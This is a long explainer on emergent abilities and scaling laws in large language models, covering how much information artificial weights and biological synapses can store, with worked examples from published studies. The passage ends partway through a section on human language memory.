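# Emergent Capabilities and Unpredictability in Large Neural Networks

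## What a neural network is and what is meant by an emergent ability

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Programmers choose how the numbers are arranged and the procedure that adjusts them, and automatic training on data sets their values. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on text. Developers have repeatedly improved these models by making them larger, and the models' average error falls with size smoothly enough for developers to plan around it. Particular abilities improve less regularly. On some tasks, models of several increasing sizes fail almost completely, and then the next size up mostly succeeds. Researchers call such abilities emergent, a usage that spread with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay and colleagues. The word is older and has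 been used more loosely, and much of the disagreement about emergence in AI comes from people using it for different things.

### Weights, tokens and training

The smallest unit of a neural network is the artificial neuron. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) describes a neuron as taking in several numbers, multiplying each by a weight, adding up the products and passing the sum through a threshold function. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2, and under a common rule that turns every negative sum into zero, the neuron outputs 0. If the second weight were 1 instead, the output would be 4. A weight, also called a parameter, is the strength of one connection. Networks stack neurons in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Havlík points out that without the threshold step, every layer would be linear, so they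 would all merge into one and the network could not represent anything complicated. A person can work through a single neuron by hand, but a large model has billions of weights, too many to follow this way.

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a few digits or a comma. A token averaged about 0.7 words for GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

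Nearly all large language models use an arrangement of neurons called the transformer. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. In the first, components called attention heads compute how relevant each earlier token is to the current position and bring in information from the relevant ones. In the sentence "Maria put down the cup because it was hot", an attention head can carry information about "cup" to the position of "it". The second part is an ordinary network of neurons that transforms the list at each position separately.

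Training starts from random weights. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to the token that came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a 50% chance and about 2.3 if it gave it 10%. The average loss over a large amount of text is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. Together, these slopes are called the gradient. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats on new batches of text many thousands of times. Nobody enters facts or rules of grammar. For example, no programmer specifies that apples grow on trees, but trained models learn this, as an explainer by Georgetown University's Center for Security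 and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes.

The starting weights and the order of the training texts are random, and a computer generates these random choices from a single number, called the seed. Runs with different seeds produce different networks, which sometimes differ in what they can do. Developers also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can test a series of checkpoints to find out when an ability appeared.

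### The pretraining scaling law

The scale of a training run means its number of weights, its amount of training data, or the number of computing operations it takes (FLOP). These usually grow together, though not always. Wei and colleagues mention Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the weights of an earlier one, Gopher, and about the same training compute. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates loss to scale. A common form is

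$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where *L* is the pretraining loss, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is a floor. Text is not fully predictable, even for a perfect reader, so some error remains at any scale. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. One shrinks as the model gets more weights, the other as it gets more data, and *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants that come from the fit. Enlarging the model while leaving the data alone soon stops paying, because the data term stays where it was.

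The reducible loss can fall slowly as compute grows. The computation in a training run is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so ten times the compute allows about 3.16 times as many weights and 3.16 times as much data. If *a* and *b* are both 0.1, an illustrative value, each term is multiplied by 3.16 to the power −0.1, which equals 10 to the power −0.05, or about 0.891. With this compute exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. Halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. The real exponents depend on the data, the model design and the fitting method. CSET notes that later work has superseded the trend in one of the first papers on transformers, though the general idea still holds.

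The law is useful because it covers a wide range. Wei and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2022 in which the loss curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train some small models, fit the constants and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and people who use a model care about particular things it can do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) calls it paradoxical that the loss is predictable while specific capabilities, inputs and outputs are not. The two are compatible because the law doesn't predict which abilities will come with a given loss. Very little of the text in a training set consists of sums, so a model could go from very bad at addition to competent with almost no change in its average loss.

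### From Anderson's essay to language models

The term "emergent" goes back to the philosopher George Henry Lewes in the 1870s, but its modern scientific use owes most to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Anderson argued against the belief that anyone who knows the laws of elementary particles can in principle reconstruct the rest of science from them. He wrote that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear", and that understanding these properties takes research of its own (quoted in Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*). Life follows the laws of chemistry, and chemistry those of physics, yet biologists have laws and concepts that no physicist would arrive at by extrapolating from a few particles. In 1982 John Hopfield applied the idea to neural networks, treating memory as a collective property of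 many simple units.

Wei and colleagues drew on Anderson through a blog post by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, which defined emergence as quantitative changes in a system producing qualitative changes in its behaviour. For language models, they narrowed this to changes in scale, calling an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models, and that scores typically stay close to random guessing up to some threshold of scale and are well above it afterwards. The definition became popular. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept from physics to computer science, puts the paper's citations at more than 5,500, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the definition but warns that other researchers dispute that the abilities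 appear suddenly.

Arithmetic is the best-known example. The paper plots scores on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication against training compute. GPT-3 models score near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, and scores begin to rise at about 2·10²² FLOP, in a model with 13 billion weights. In LaMDA, a series of models from Google, scores begin to rise at about 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion weights.

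The GPT-3 paper gives the underlying numbers for addition separately. Each prompt contained fifty solved problems followed by a new one, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right. This method, called few-shot prompting, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The table shows the results for three-digit addition alongside those for TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

| GPT-3 model | Three-digit addition, % correct | TriviaQA, % correct |
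|---|---|---|
| Small (125 million weights) | 0.15 | 7.0 |
| Medium | 0.45 | 16.3 |
| Large | 0.30 | 26.5 |
| XL | 0.55 | 32.1 |
| 2.7 billion weights | 0.75 | 42.3 |
| 6.7 billion weights | 0.90 | 51.6 |
| 13 billion weights | 8.4 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion weights | 80.4 | 71.2 |

Someone who had seen only the first six rows would have had good reason to expect steady progress in general knowledge and next to none in addition. A program that always answered 999, the likeliest sum of two such numbers, would be right one time in a thousand, so even the 6.7-billion-parameter model did little better than that. The largest model had not simply memorised the answers either. A search of the training data for 2,000 of the addition problems found 17 of them. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests a calculation that went wrong.

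However, the table may make the rise look more sudden than it is. The number of weights grows more than thirteenfold between the last two rows, and the series has no model in between. If a model with 50 billion weights had scored 40%, as it might have, the rise would look much more gradual. Critics have since traced much of the jump to the all-or-nothing scoring.

The threshold for addition also differs between models, by a factor of about five in compute between GPT-3 and LaMDA. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, Wei and colleagues found that the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models scored near random, while a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion weights, fewer than either, scored higher. They suspected that better training data and design changes, such as splitting numbers into single digits, were responsible, but nobody had run the experiment that would separate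 the causes. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 98.5% to 100% on simple addition for three base models (models after pretraining only) with 7 to 9 billion weights. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but models of this size can now do what GPT-3 could not do reliably with about twenty times as many weights.

Sharp rises are also only one of several patterns. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and found that some improved smoothly with model size, some stayed flat for every model, and others jumped. They found no clear rule for which kinds of task jump. Arithmetic and mathematics, the showcase examples of emergence, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks. They also extended the term "emergent" to techniques. For example, asking a model to write out its intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with around 10²³ FLOP or more.

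### Three claims under one word

CSET fairly objects that the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though the rest of the paper treats both as essential. Taken literally, the definition would include an ability that grew from nothing in tiny steps over ten model sizes. In practice, calling an ability "emergent" implies that nobody designed it in, that the score rises sharply with scale, and that nobody predicted it. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

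The broadest sense of emergence concerns an ability's origin. People design the structure of a network and its training algorithm, and everything else comes out of training, so, as CSET puts it, every ability of a trained network is emergent. Havlík uses the example of a network that recognises cats, including cats that were not in its training pictures. This ability is spread over the weights rather than contained in any single neuron or layer. Abilities can be undesigned to different degrees. A developer who adds a million solved sums to the training data wants the model to add, and leaves only the procedure to gradient descent. The TriviaQA column shows that an undesigned ability can also improve without a sudden jump. Nobody wrote the answers into GPT-3, yet its scores climb steadily from 7% to 71%. Wei and colleagues hesitate to call this emergent because the curve is smooth and predictable.

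Pocket calculators can gain an ability suddenly as the number of digit positions increases. A calculator with eight positions cannot add nine-digit numbers, but one with nine positions can. The ability is missing in every smaller calculator and complete in the next size up, which satisfies the one-sentence definition of an emergent ability. However, an engineer designed it in and could have named the exact size at which it would appear.

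People misjudged how quickly chess programs would improve, even though programmers wrote the playing ability of the early ones by hand and the programs gained strength gradually over decades. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but no machine beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

Keeping these claims separate prevents much confusion. CSET quotes a line from the American television programme *60 Minutes* about AI systems "teaching themselves skills", which makes the ordinary fact that nobody designed these abilities sound like a discovery about the machine's initiative. Critics can confuse the claims too. Showing that a jump in performance disappears under a different scoring method changes our understanding of the shape of the improvement. The ability is still undesigned, and whether anyone could have predicted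 it depends on what people knew to measure beforehand.

The claim that emergent abilities can't be predicted needs the most care, because an ability is unpredictable only for a given method of prediction. Wei and colleagues rule out one method, simple extrapolation from the scores of smaller models. Their strongest evidence comes from Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it when given one example. Its developers suspected the model's design or training objective, and suggested building a model of comparable size that reads text in both directions. PaLM, with 540 billion weights and about eight times the compute of GPT-3, then scored clearly above chance without such a redesign. The developers' diagnosis was reasonable given the flat scores, but it was wrong. This doesn't show that a better prediction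 method would also have failed.

Anderson was writing about new laws at new levels of organisation, which is not quite what any of the three claims describes. Berti and colleagues argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in his sense. They favour a stricter test from a 2025 paper by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, which requires researchers to find a simpler description of the network's internal workings that predicts the behaviour without reference to the individual weights. By that standard, a jump on a benchmark is at most a reason to examine those workings. Researchers have so far applied such a test to only a handful of the 137 emergent abilities catalogued by Wei and colleagues.

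## How much information an artificial weight holds

Whatever a network learns in training is in its weights, so the number of weights limits how much it can learn. Researchers have calculated this limit for simple networks and measured it for small language models, where it is between 2 and 4 bits per weight.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three such questions, so it carries three bits. In general, picking out one of *k* equally likely possibilities carries log₂ *k* bits. Training loss measures the same quantity in a different unit. If the model gave a token a 50% chance, the loss for that token is 0.69, which equals one bit. A weight usually takes up 16 bits on a disk, but this section is about how much of the training data someone could reconstruct with the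 help of the weights.

### Hopfield's network and Gardner's limit

The network that Hopfield described in 1982 can store whole patterns even though no single connection holds any of them. It has *N* units, each either on (+1) or off (−1), and a weight for every pair of units. To store *p* patterns, one sets the weights to

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{p} \xi_i^{\mu}\,\xi_j^{\mu}$$

where *ξ* with indices *i* and *μ* is the state of unit *i* in pattern *μ*. Each pattern raises the weight between two units that have the same state in it and lowers the weight between two that differ. Suppose a network of three units stores (+1, +1, −1) and (+1, −1, −1). For the first two units, one pattern raises the weight and the other lowers it by the same amount, which leaves zero. For the first and third units, both patterns lower it. Every weight is a sum over all the patterns, and even a weight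 of zero can be the result of storing two of them.

To recall a pattern, the network starts from a fragment or damaged copy of it. Each unit in turn adds up the states of the others, multiplied by the weights, and switches on if the sum is positive and off if it is negative. If the starting point is close enough to a stored pattern, the network settles into that pattern or very near it. Kropff and Treves, in *The storage capacity of Potts models for semantic memory retrieval*, use a network of this family to model human memory for concepts, in which an object's shape and colour are enough to recall the rest of the concept.

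The network fails abruptly if it stores too many patterns. When a unit adds up its inputs, the pattern being recalled contributes a signal of size 1, while the other stored patterns together contribute noise of typical size √(*p*/*N*). Each unit that takes the wrong value adds to the noise for the rest. Above a critical load, these errors multiply until the network settles in a state that barely resembles the pattern. Hopfield found a limit of about 0.15*N* patterns in simulations, and in 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated it as 0.138*N*. A network of 1,000 units can therefore recall about 138 patterns with few errors, but if it stores 200, it can recall hardly any of them, even those it stored first.

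Those 138 patterns contain 138,000 bits, and the network has 499,500 weights, so each weight holds about 0.28 bits. Other codes allow many more patterns. In Kropff and Treves's model, each unit can be inactive or in one of *S* active states, and the number of patterns that the network can store grows roughly as

$$p_c \sim \frac{c\,S^2}{a}$$

where *c* is the number of other units to which each unit connects and *a* is the fraction of units active in a pattern. But each connection now needs about *S*² weights, and a pattern with few active units carries less information. The capacity is still at most a fraction of a bit per weight, which is why bits are a better measure than the number of memories.

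Hopfield's formula is only one way to set the weights. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner asked how much a network could store with the best possible weights. She considered a single layer, in which *N* inputs feed one output through *N* weights. Each of *p* random input patterns has a right answer, +1 or −1, chosen by the toss of a coin. As *p* grows, fewer and fewer settings of the weights get every answer right, and in a large network the last of them disappears at

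$$\frac{p}{N} = \left[\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty} \frac{dt}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-t^2/2}\,(t+\kappa)^2\right]^{-1}$$

Here *κ* is the margin by which each sum must clear the threshold, in units of the typical size of a random sum. With no margin, the integral equals ½ and the limit is two patterns per weight, or 2 bits per weight, since each answer is one bit. A margin of 1 keeps the output right even if some inputs are wrong, but it reduces the limit to about 0.52 patterns per weight.

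Thomas Cover had found the same limit in 1965 by counting. Out of the 2ᵖ possible sets of answers to *p* random patterns, a layer with *N* weights can learn

$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{k}$$

which is exactly half of them when *p* = 2*N*. The threshold is gradual in small networks and sharp in large ones. With 100 weights, the share of learnable sets falls from about 93% at 180 patterns to about 9% at 220. With 10,000 weights, it falls from practically all at 18,000 patterns to practically none at 22,000.

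Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that theorists have not derived a comparable figure for modern transformers with many layers. Researchers have to measure it by training models.

### Measurements on biographies and random strings

Nobody knows how many bits of knowledge a collection of web pages contains, so *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) uses descriptions of invented people instead. A program picks each person's details at random and writes them into ordinary English sentences. Because the details are random, a model cannot work them out from anything else, and the number of bits can be calculated from the number of possible values.

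| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 1.00 |
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | fixed by the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The city of work adds no information because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters. Names add a little, about 7 bits each when a million people's names are drawn from 160 million possible names.

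A model earns partial credit for partial knowledge. If it gives the right employer a probability of one half, it is one bit short of certainty and gets 7.04 of the 8.04 bits. If it spreads its guess evenly over all 263 employers, it gets nothing. The capacity per weight is then

$$R = \frac{N\left(\log_2 N_0 - \ell_{\text{name}}\right) + N\left(\log_2 S_0 - \ell_{\text{details}}\right)}{P}$$

where *N* is now the number of people, *N*₀ the number of possible names, *S*₀ the number of possible combinations of details and *P* the number of weights. The two losses, *ℓ*, are in bits, and they cover only the tokens that state a name or a detail. Predicting "was born on" earns no credit.

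Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with between 1 million and 500 million weights. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models held slightly more than 2 bits per weight, and none held more than 2.3. Models given at most 1.8 bits of data per weight learned nearly all of it. The result hardly depended on the network's depth or width. It held even without the ordinary neuron layers, so attention heads can store facts too.

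Repetition affected capacity more than the model's design did. Capacity fell from 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times to about 1 bit when it appeared only 100 times. The repetitions did not have to be identical, and varied wording worked slightly better. When seven-eighths of the training text consisted of biographies of people who almost never appeared twice, capacity for the useful facts fell twentyfold at 100 appearances, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a special marker in front of the useful biographies reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. Most facts on the web are rare, so 2 bits per weight is closer to a maximum than to what a model trained on the web holds.

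Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8 after training barely reduced the models' capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits per weight. The facts aren't stored in separate layers. Allen-Zhu and Li mention that removing the last layer from a model near its capacity can destroy much more than that layer's share of the knowledge, but they left the experiment out of the paper.

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training models of 100,000 to 20 million weights on strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each string carries 704 bits. The amount memorised is the information in the strings minus the bits needed to encode them using the model's predictions. As the researchers added strings, this amount rose and then levelled off at between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights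 memorised at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 strings.

Storing the weights at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average information per weight only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. That is a 9% increase for twice the disk space, so most of the extra bits held no information about the data. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the best weights.

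The two teams counted different things, which probably explains much of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits. A model trained on biographies also uses weights to learn how English sentences work and the names of the 300 universities, but the 2-bit figure doesn't include that information. With random strings, there is nothing else to learn and every token is included in the measurement. Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer. Their million training steps, with 2,048 strings in each, would go through a set of 36,000 strings about 57,000 times. Neither team trained on the other's data, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes. Morris and colleagues describe the 2-bit figure as an estimate made "via quantization", meaning by rounding the weights, but Allen-Zhu and Li found it in models whose weights they hadn't rounded.

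### What happens when the data exceed capacity

Hopfield's network collapses when the data exceed its capacity, but a transformer does not. When a transformer is trained on random strings beyond its capacity, the total information it stores stays near the plateau, so it stores a smaller share of the data.

With ordinary text, a model can also learn patterns that apply to passages it has not seen. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on web text and counted as memorised only the information a model held about its training passages that a stronger model could not have predicted. This amount rose with the size of the training set until the model reached its capacity, and then fell. The loss on unseen text got worse as the data approached that capacity and improved quickly once they exceeded it. One theory, they write, is that a model without room for each passage has to share information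 between passages, and shared information also helps with new text. They call the change "grokking", although that word usually refers to a sudden improvement late in training on a fixed set of data. With the largest training sets, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than unseen passages.

Commercial models are far past this point. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store one bit for every 520 tokens.

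A model with a trillion weights would hold 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes, at 2 bits per weight, and 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per weight. The weights take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Two trillion bits is enough for the details of 42 billion invented people, about five times the population of the world. However, each biography would have to appear about a thousand times in the training text. At about 50 words per biography, the text would run to more than two quadrillion words, well over a hundred times the training text of the 8-billion-weight model. The calculation also assumes that the capacity per weight stays the same in models thousands of times larger than those in the experiments.

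### Inferring the size of closed models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their strongest models. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tries to infer these sizes from the facts that the models can recall (*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first released in April 2026). He reasons that a model cannot deduce the year an obscure museum opened, so one that reliably recalls many such facts must have stored them, and storing them takes weights.

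The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Li gave it to 93 models of known size, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, and fitted a straight line:

$$A = \alpha \log_{10} N + \beta$$

*A* is the share of correct answers, averaged over the levels, and *N* is the number of weights. Multiplying *N* by ten raises *A* by about 16 percentage points. Li estimates the size of a closed model by finding the *N* at which the line matches the model's score. The measurements of 2 and 3.6 bits motivate the method, but the calculation doesn't use them.

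Li checked the method by leaving out one model at a time and estimating its size from the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. A few were far off, including an estimate of about 490 billion weights for an Nvidia model that has 70 billion. The 90% interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the revised paper gives 4.7 trillion weights, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. This is an extrapolation, because Li's only two reference points at the top of the range were at about 1 and 1.6 trillion. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus drop from 892 billion weights for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to refusals.

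The first version had put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion weights. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the analysis and found two serious faults. Li's scoring took points off for wrong answers, and his code raised any negative score for a level to zero, although the paper said it did not. This raised the scores of small models, which guess a lot, and flattened the fitted line, so that a high score corresponded to a much larger model. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers, often because several researchers shared a name. With both faults corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion weights, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC took the change as evidence that the method depends too heavily on arbitrary choices, and did not claim that the new estimate was the true size.

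Li agreed, replying that he and his AI tools had produced the paper in about four days without review, and that reasonable scoring choices put GPT-5.5 anywhere from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion weights. The revised version no longer takes points off for wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions. Its intervals still don't account for the choice of scoring rule, so the true uncertainty is wider than a factor of 3.2. The estimates can distinguish a model with 50 billion weights from one with several trillion, but not much finer differences.

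### Why capacity does not determine ability

A model can store a fact and still be unable to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models further on questions and answers about half of the invented people, then tested them on the other half. Models trained on many wordings of each biography could answer most of the questions. Models trained on only one wording of each biography stored nearly as many bits, but the same researchers had found earlier that such models can complete the biographies' sentences and answer almost none of the questions.

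Models' reasoning can also improve while their capacity for facts stays the same. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no significant improvement over time in the recall of obscure facts at a given number of weights. Sturb and LawrenceC tried hard to refute the first version of this result and could not. Over roughly the same period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month at a given size.

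Lack of room also doesn't explain why the smaller GPT-3 models could not add. A complete table of the sums of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries of at most 11 bits each, or 11 million bits. At 2 bits per weight, the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights had room for more than 13 billion bits, so the table would have taken up less than a thousandth of that space.

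## How much a synapse holds, and whether artificial networks store knowledge better

Brains also store what they learn in connections. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, a hundred times as many connections as a model with a trillion weights. Yet a chatbot can answer questions on far more subjects than any person can. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hopfield for work on neural networks, has argued that artificial networks must therefore have a better way of storing knowledge. Judging his argument requires knowing how much a synapse can hold and how much people remember.

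### How a synapse stores a change

A neuron signals by sending brief electrical pulses, called spikes, down a long fibre called the axon. The axon forms synapses with other neurons, mostly on their dendrites, the branches that receive signals. When a spike reaches a synapse, the axon may release a small packet of chemicals, which makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to send a spike of its own. Many synapses sit on a spine, a tiny bump on the dendrite with a rounded head and a thin neck.

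If the two neurons are repeatedly active at nearly the same time, the synapse can become stronger or weaker, depending on which of them fires first. A stronger synapse has a larger spine head with more receptors, and its axon keeps more packets ready for release. Neuroscientists use spine head volume to estimate a synapse's strength because they can measure it for hundreds of synapses in electron microscope images of the same piece of tissue. According to *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity*, the correlation between volume and strength is strong but not perfect.

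A synapse is much less reliable than a weight. A weight of 0.5 halves its input every time, whereas many spikes that reach a synapse release no neurotransmitter. Synapses also form and disappear. In 2015 Alessio Attardo and colleagues watched spines in the hippocampus of living mice, a region needed for forming new memories of facts and events, and estimated that they last one to two weeks on average. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* notes that sensory experience can directly cause new spines to grow.

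A brain can store information both in the pattern of connections between its neurons and in the strength of those connections. Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, call the two together the storage state, as distinct from the activity state, the pattern of neurons firing at a given moment. Training a language model normally changes only the connection strengths.

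### Estimates from pairs of synapses

A synapse's size can hold information only if the brain sets it precisely. If the same history of activity could produce almost any size, nobody could infer much about the history from the size. An ideal test of this precision would compare two synapses with identical histories. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, realised that such pairs occur naturally, because an axon sometimes forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same spikes and are on the same receiving neuron, so their sizes should match except for random error.

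The team reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres, less than a tenth of the width of a human hair. It contained 449 synapses, with 287 complete spines and ten usable pairs. Images from two other rats supplied seven more pairs. The team measured how much the volumes in each pair differed using the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The median CV was 0.083, and small spines matched as closely as large ones. When an axon had synapses on two different dendrites, the CV was 0.39 and the volumes matched no better than those of spines picked at random.

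The largest spine head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. The researchers then calculated how many bell curves, each with a CV of 0.083, fit into this range if neighbouring curves overlap by 31%:

$$n = \frac{\log 60}{\log\left(1 + 2\,z\,\mathrm{CV}\right)}$$

The chosen overlap gives a *z* of about 1.015. Each size is about 17% larger than the one below it, and 26 such steps cover the whole range. A synapse with 26 possible sizes can hold 4.7 bits. Researchers had previously assumed one or two bits, according to Neuroscience News.

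These sizes are distinguishable only by a loose standard. Someone deciding which of two neighbouring sizes a spine head belonged to would be right 69% of the time. Raising the standard to 76% reduces the number of sizes to 23 and the information to 4.5 bits.

Such precision is surprising in a synapse that often fails to respond. If each spike causes a release with probability *p*, the number of spikes needed to average out the randomness is

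$$m = \frac{1-p}{p\,\mathrm{CV}^2}$$

At a release probability of 10%, this comes to 1,306 spikes, or about 22 minutes at one spike per second. At 50%, it comes to 145 spikes, or less than two and a half minutes. Bartol and colleagues suggest that slow chemical reactions inside the spine do the averaging. Other sources of randomness, which their calculation leaves out, would make the required time longer.

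Several of the same researchers later replaced the bell curves with a simpler count. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) sorted 288 spine heads from the original block by volume. They put the smallest in a bin with every other spine head close enough to it in size, started a new bin with the next one up, and so on. Two spine heads were close enough if their CV was below 0.12, the median for the ten pairs in the block. Most of the increase from the earlier figure of 0.083 probably comes from a different formula for the standard deviation, which gives a result √2 times as large for two values.

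This produced 24 bins. Equally full bins would hold 4.59 bits, but some contain many more spines than others, which reduces the figure to 4.1. The new method counts only sizes that spines have, whereas the old one assumed that sizes filled the whole range. Adding a single very large spine head from an earlier study would raise the old method's count to 39 but the new method's only to 25. The sample is still small, and the standard error on the 24 sizes is 5.4.

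The revision made little difference for this part of the hippocampus, but synapses elsewhere seem to hold less. In the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues found that spines came in only five sizes and held 2 bits each. Within 30 minutes of stimulation that strengthens synapses, the spines there came in ten sizes and held 3 bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* reports between 1.9 and 3.4 bits for different populations of spines in mammals. For rat hippocampus it gives 2.7 to 2.8 bits, and it attributes the difference from the higher estimates to the method of calculation.

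All these estimates treat every distinguishable size as a possible record of experience, which may be wrong. In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) found that they could describe the size of a synapse in the visual cortex of mice as the sum of a two-valued part, large or small, and a continuous part. When two synapses connected the same pair of neurons, the two-valued parts usually matched but the continuous parts did not. If the synapses' shared history affects only the parts that match, each synapse records about one bit.

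Rat synapses may also be a poor guide to human ones. Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues (2016), in *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release*, compared one type of connection in the two species and found 6.2 release sites per synaptic contact in humans and 1.6 in rats.

### Information in the wiring

If a synapse could have formed at any of *k* places, its location carries up to log₂ *k* bits, in addition to the information in its strength. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* derives this limit by counting possible targets, just as one can count possible strengths. For example, an axon that can reach 1,000 sites could store about 10 bits by connecting to one of them, more than twice as much as the synapse's strength holds. Across 100 trillion synapses, that would add a quadrillion bits.

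These are upper limits. An outside observer with a complete map of the brain could read every location and strength, but the brain has to recover the information through the firing of its neurons. This can greatly reduce how much is recovered. In Hopfield's network, the weights can take many values, but the network recalls only about 0.28 bits per weight. One also cannot simply add up the bits in separate synapses. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* finds that synapses in Hopfield-type networks interact, so a group can hold information that its members do not hold separately.

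When synapses have a limited number of strengths, new memories automatically overwrite old ones, but this does not necessarily reduce how much a network can store. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated that such synapses can store about as much as synapses with unlimited, continuous strengths, provided the number of synapses per neuron stays below a critical value. That value is comparable to the numbers found in biology.

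### What people demonstrably remember

The psychologist Thomas Landauer took the opposite approach in 1986 and estimated how much people must store to perform as they do on memory tests. In one calculation, he imagined that a person stores each picture as a random code. If the codes were too short, they would often coincide, and the person would mistake new pictures for old ones. He worked out from people's actual accuracy that the codes must be 10 to 14 bits long. In another calculation, he estimated how many words Stanford students knew and allowed 30 to 50 bits for each. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) report in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* that all his methods gave a total of around a billion bits (125 megabytes), which is one bit for every 100,000 synapses.

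A larger experiment in 2008 by Timothy Brady and colleagues gave a similar figure, 13.8 bits per picture. Participants had seen 2,500 pictures of objects once each, for three seconds. A recognition test measures only the information someone needs to tell the pictures apart, so it misses other details they may remember, such as the scratches on a teapot. Lawrence Hunter criticised Landauer's estimate in 1988 as a measure of human capacities, and Landauer replied that he had estimated how much people remember, not how much they could remember.

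Mollica and Piantadosi made a more detailed estimate for language alone. They define what a learner has gained as the uncertainty before learning minus the uncertainty afterwards:

$$\Delta H = H[R] - H[R \mid D]$$

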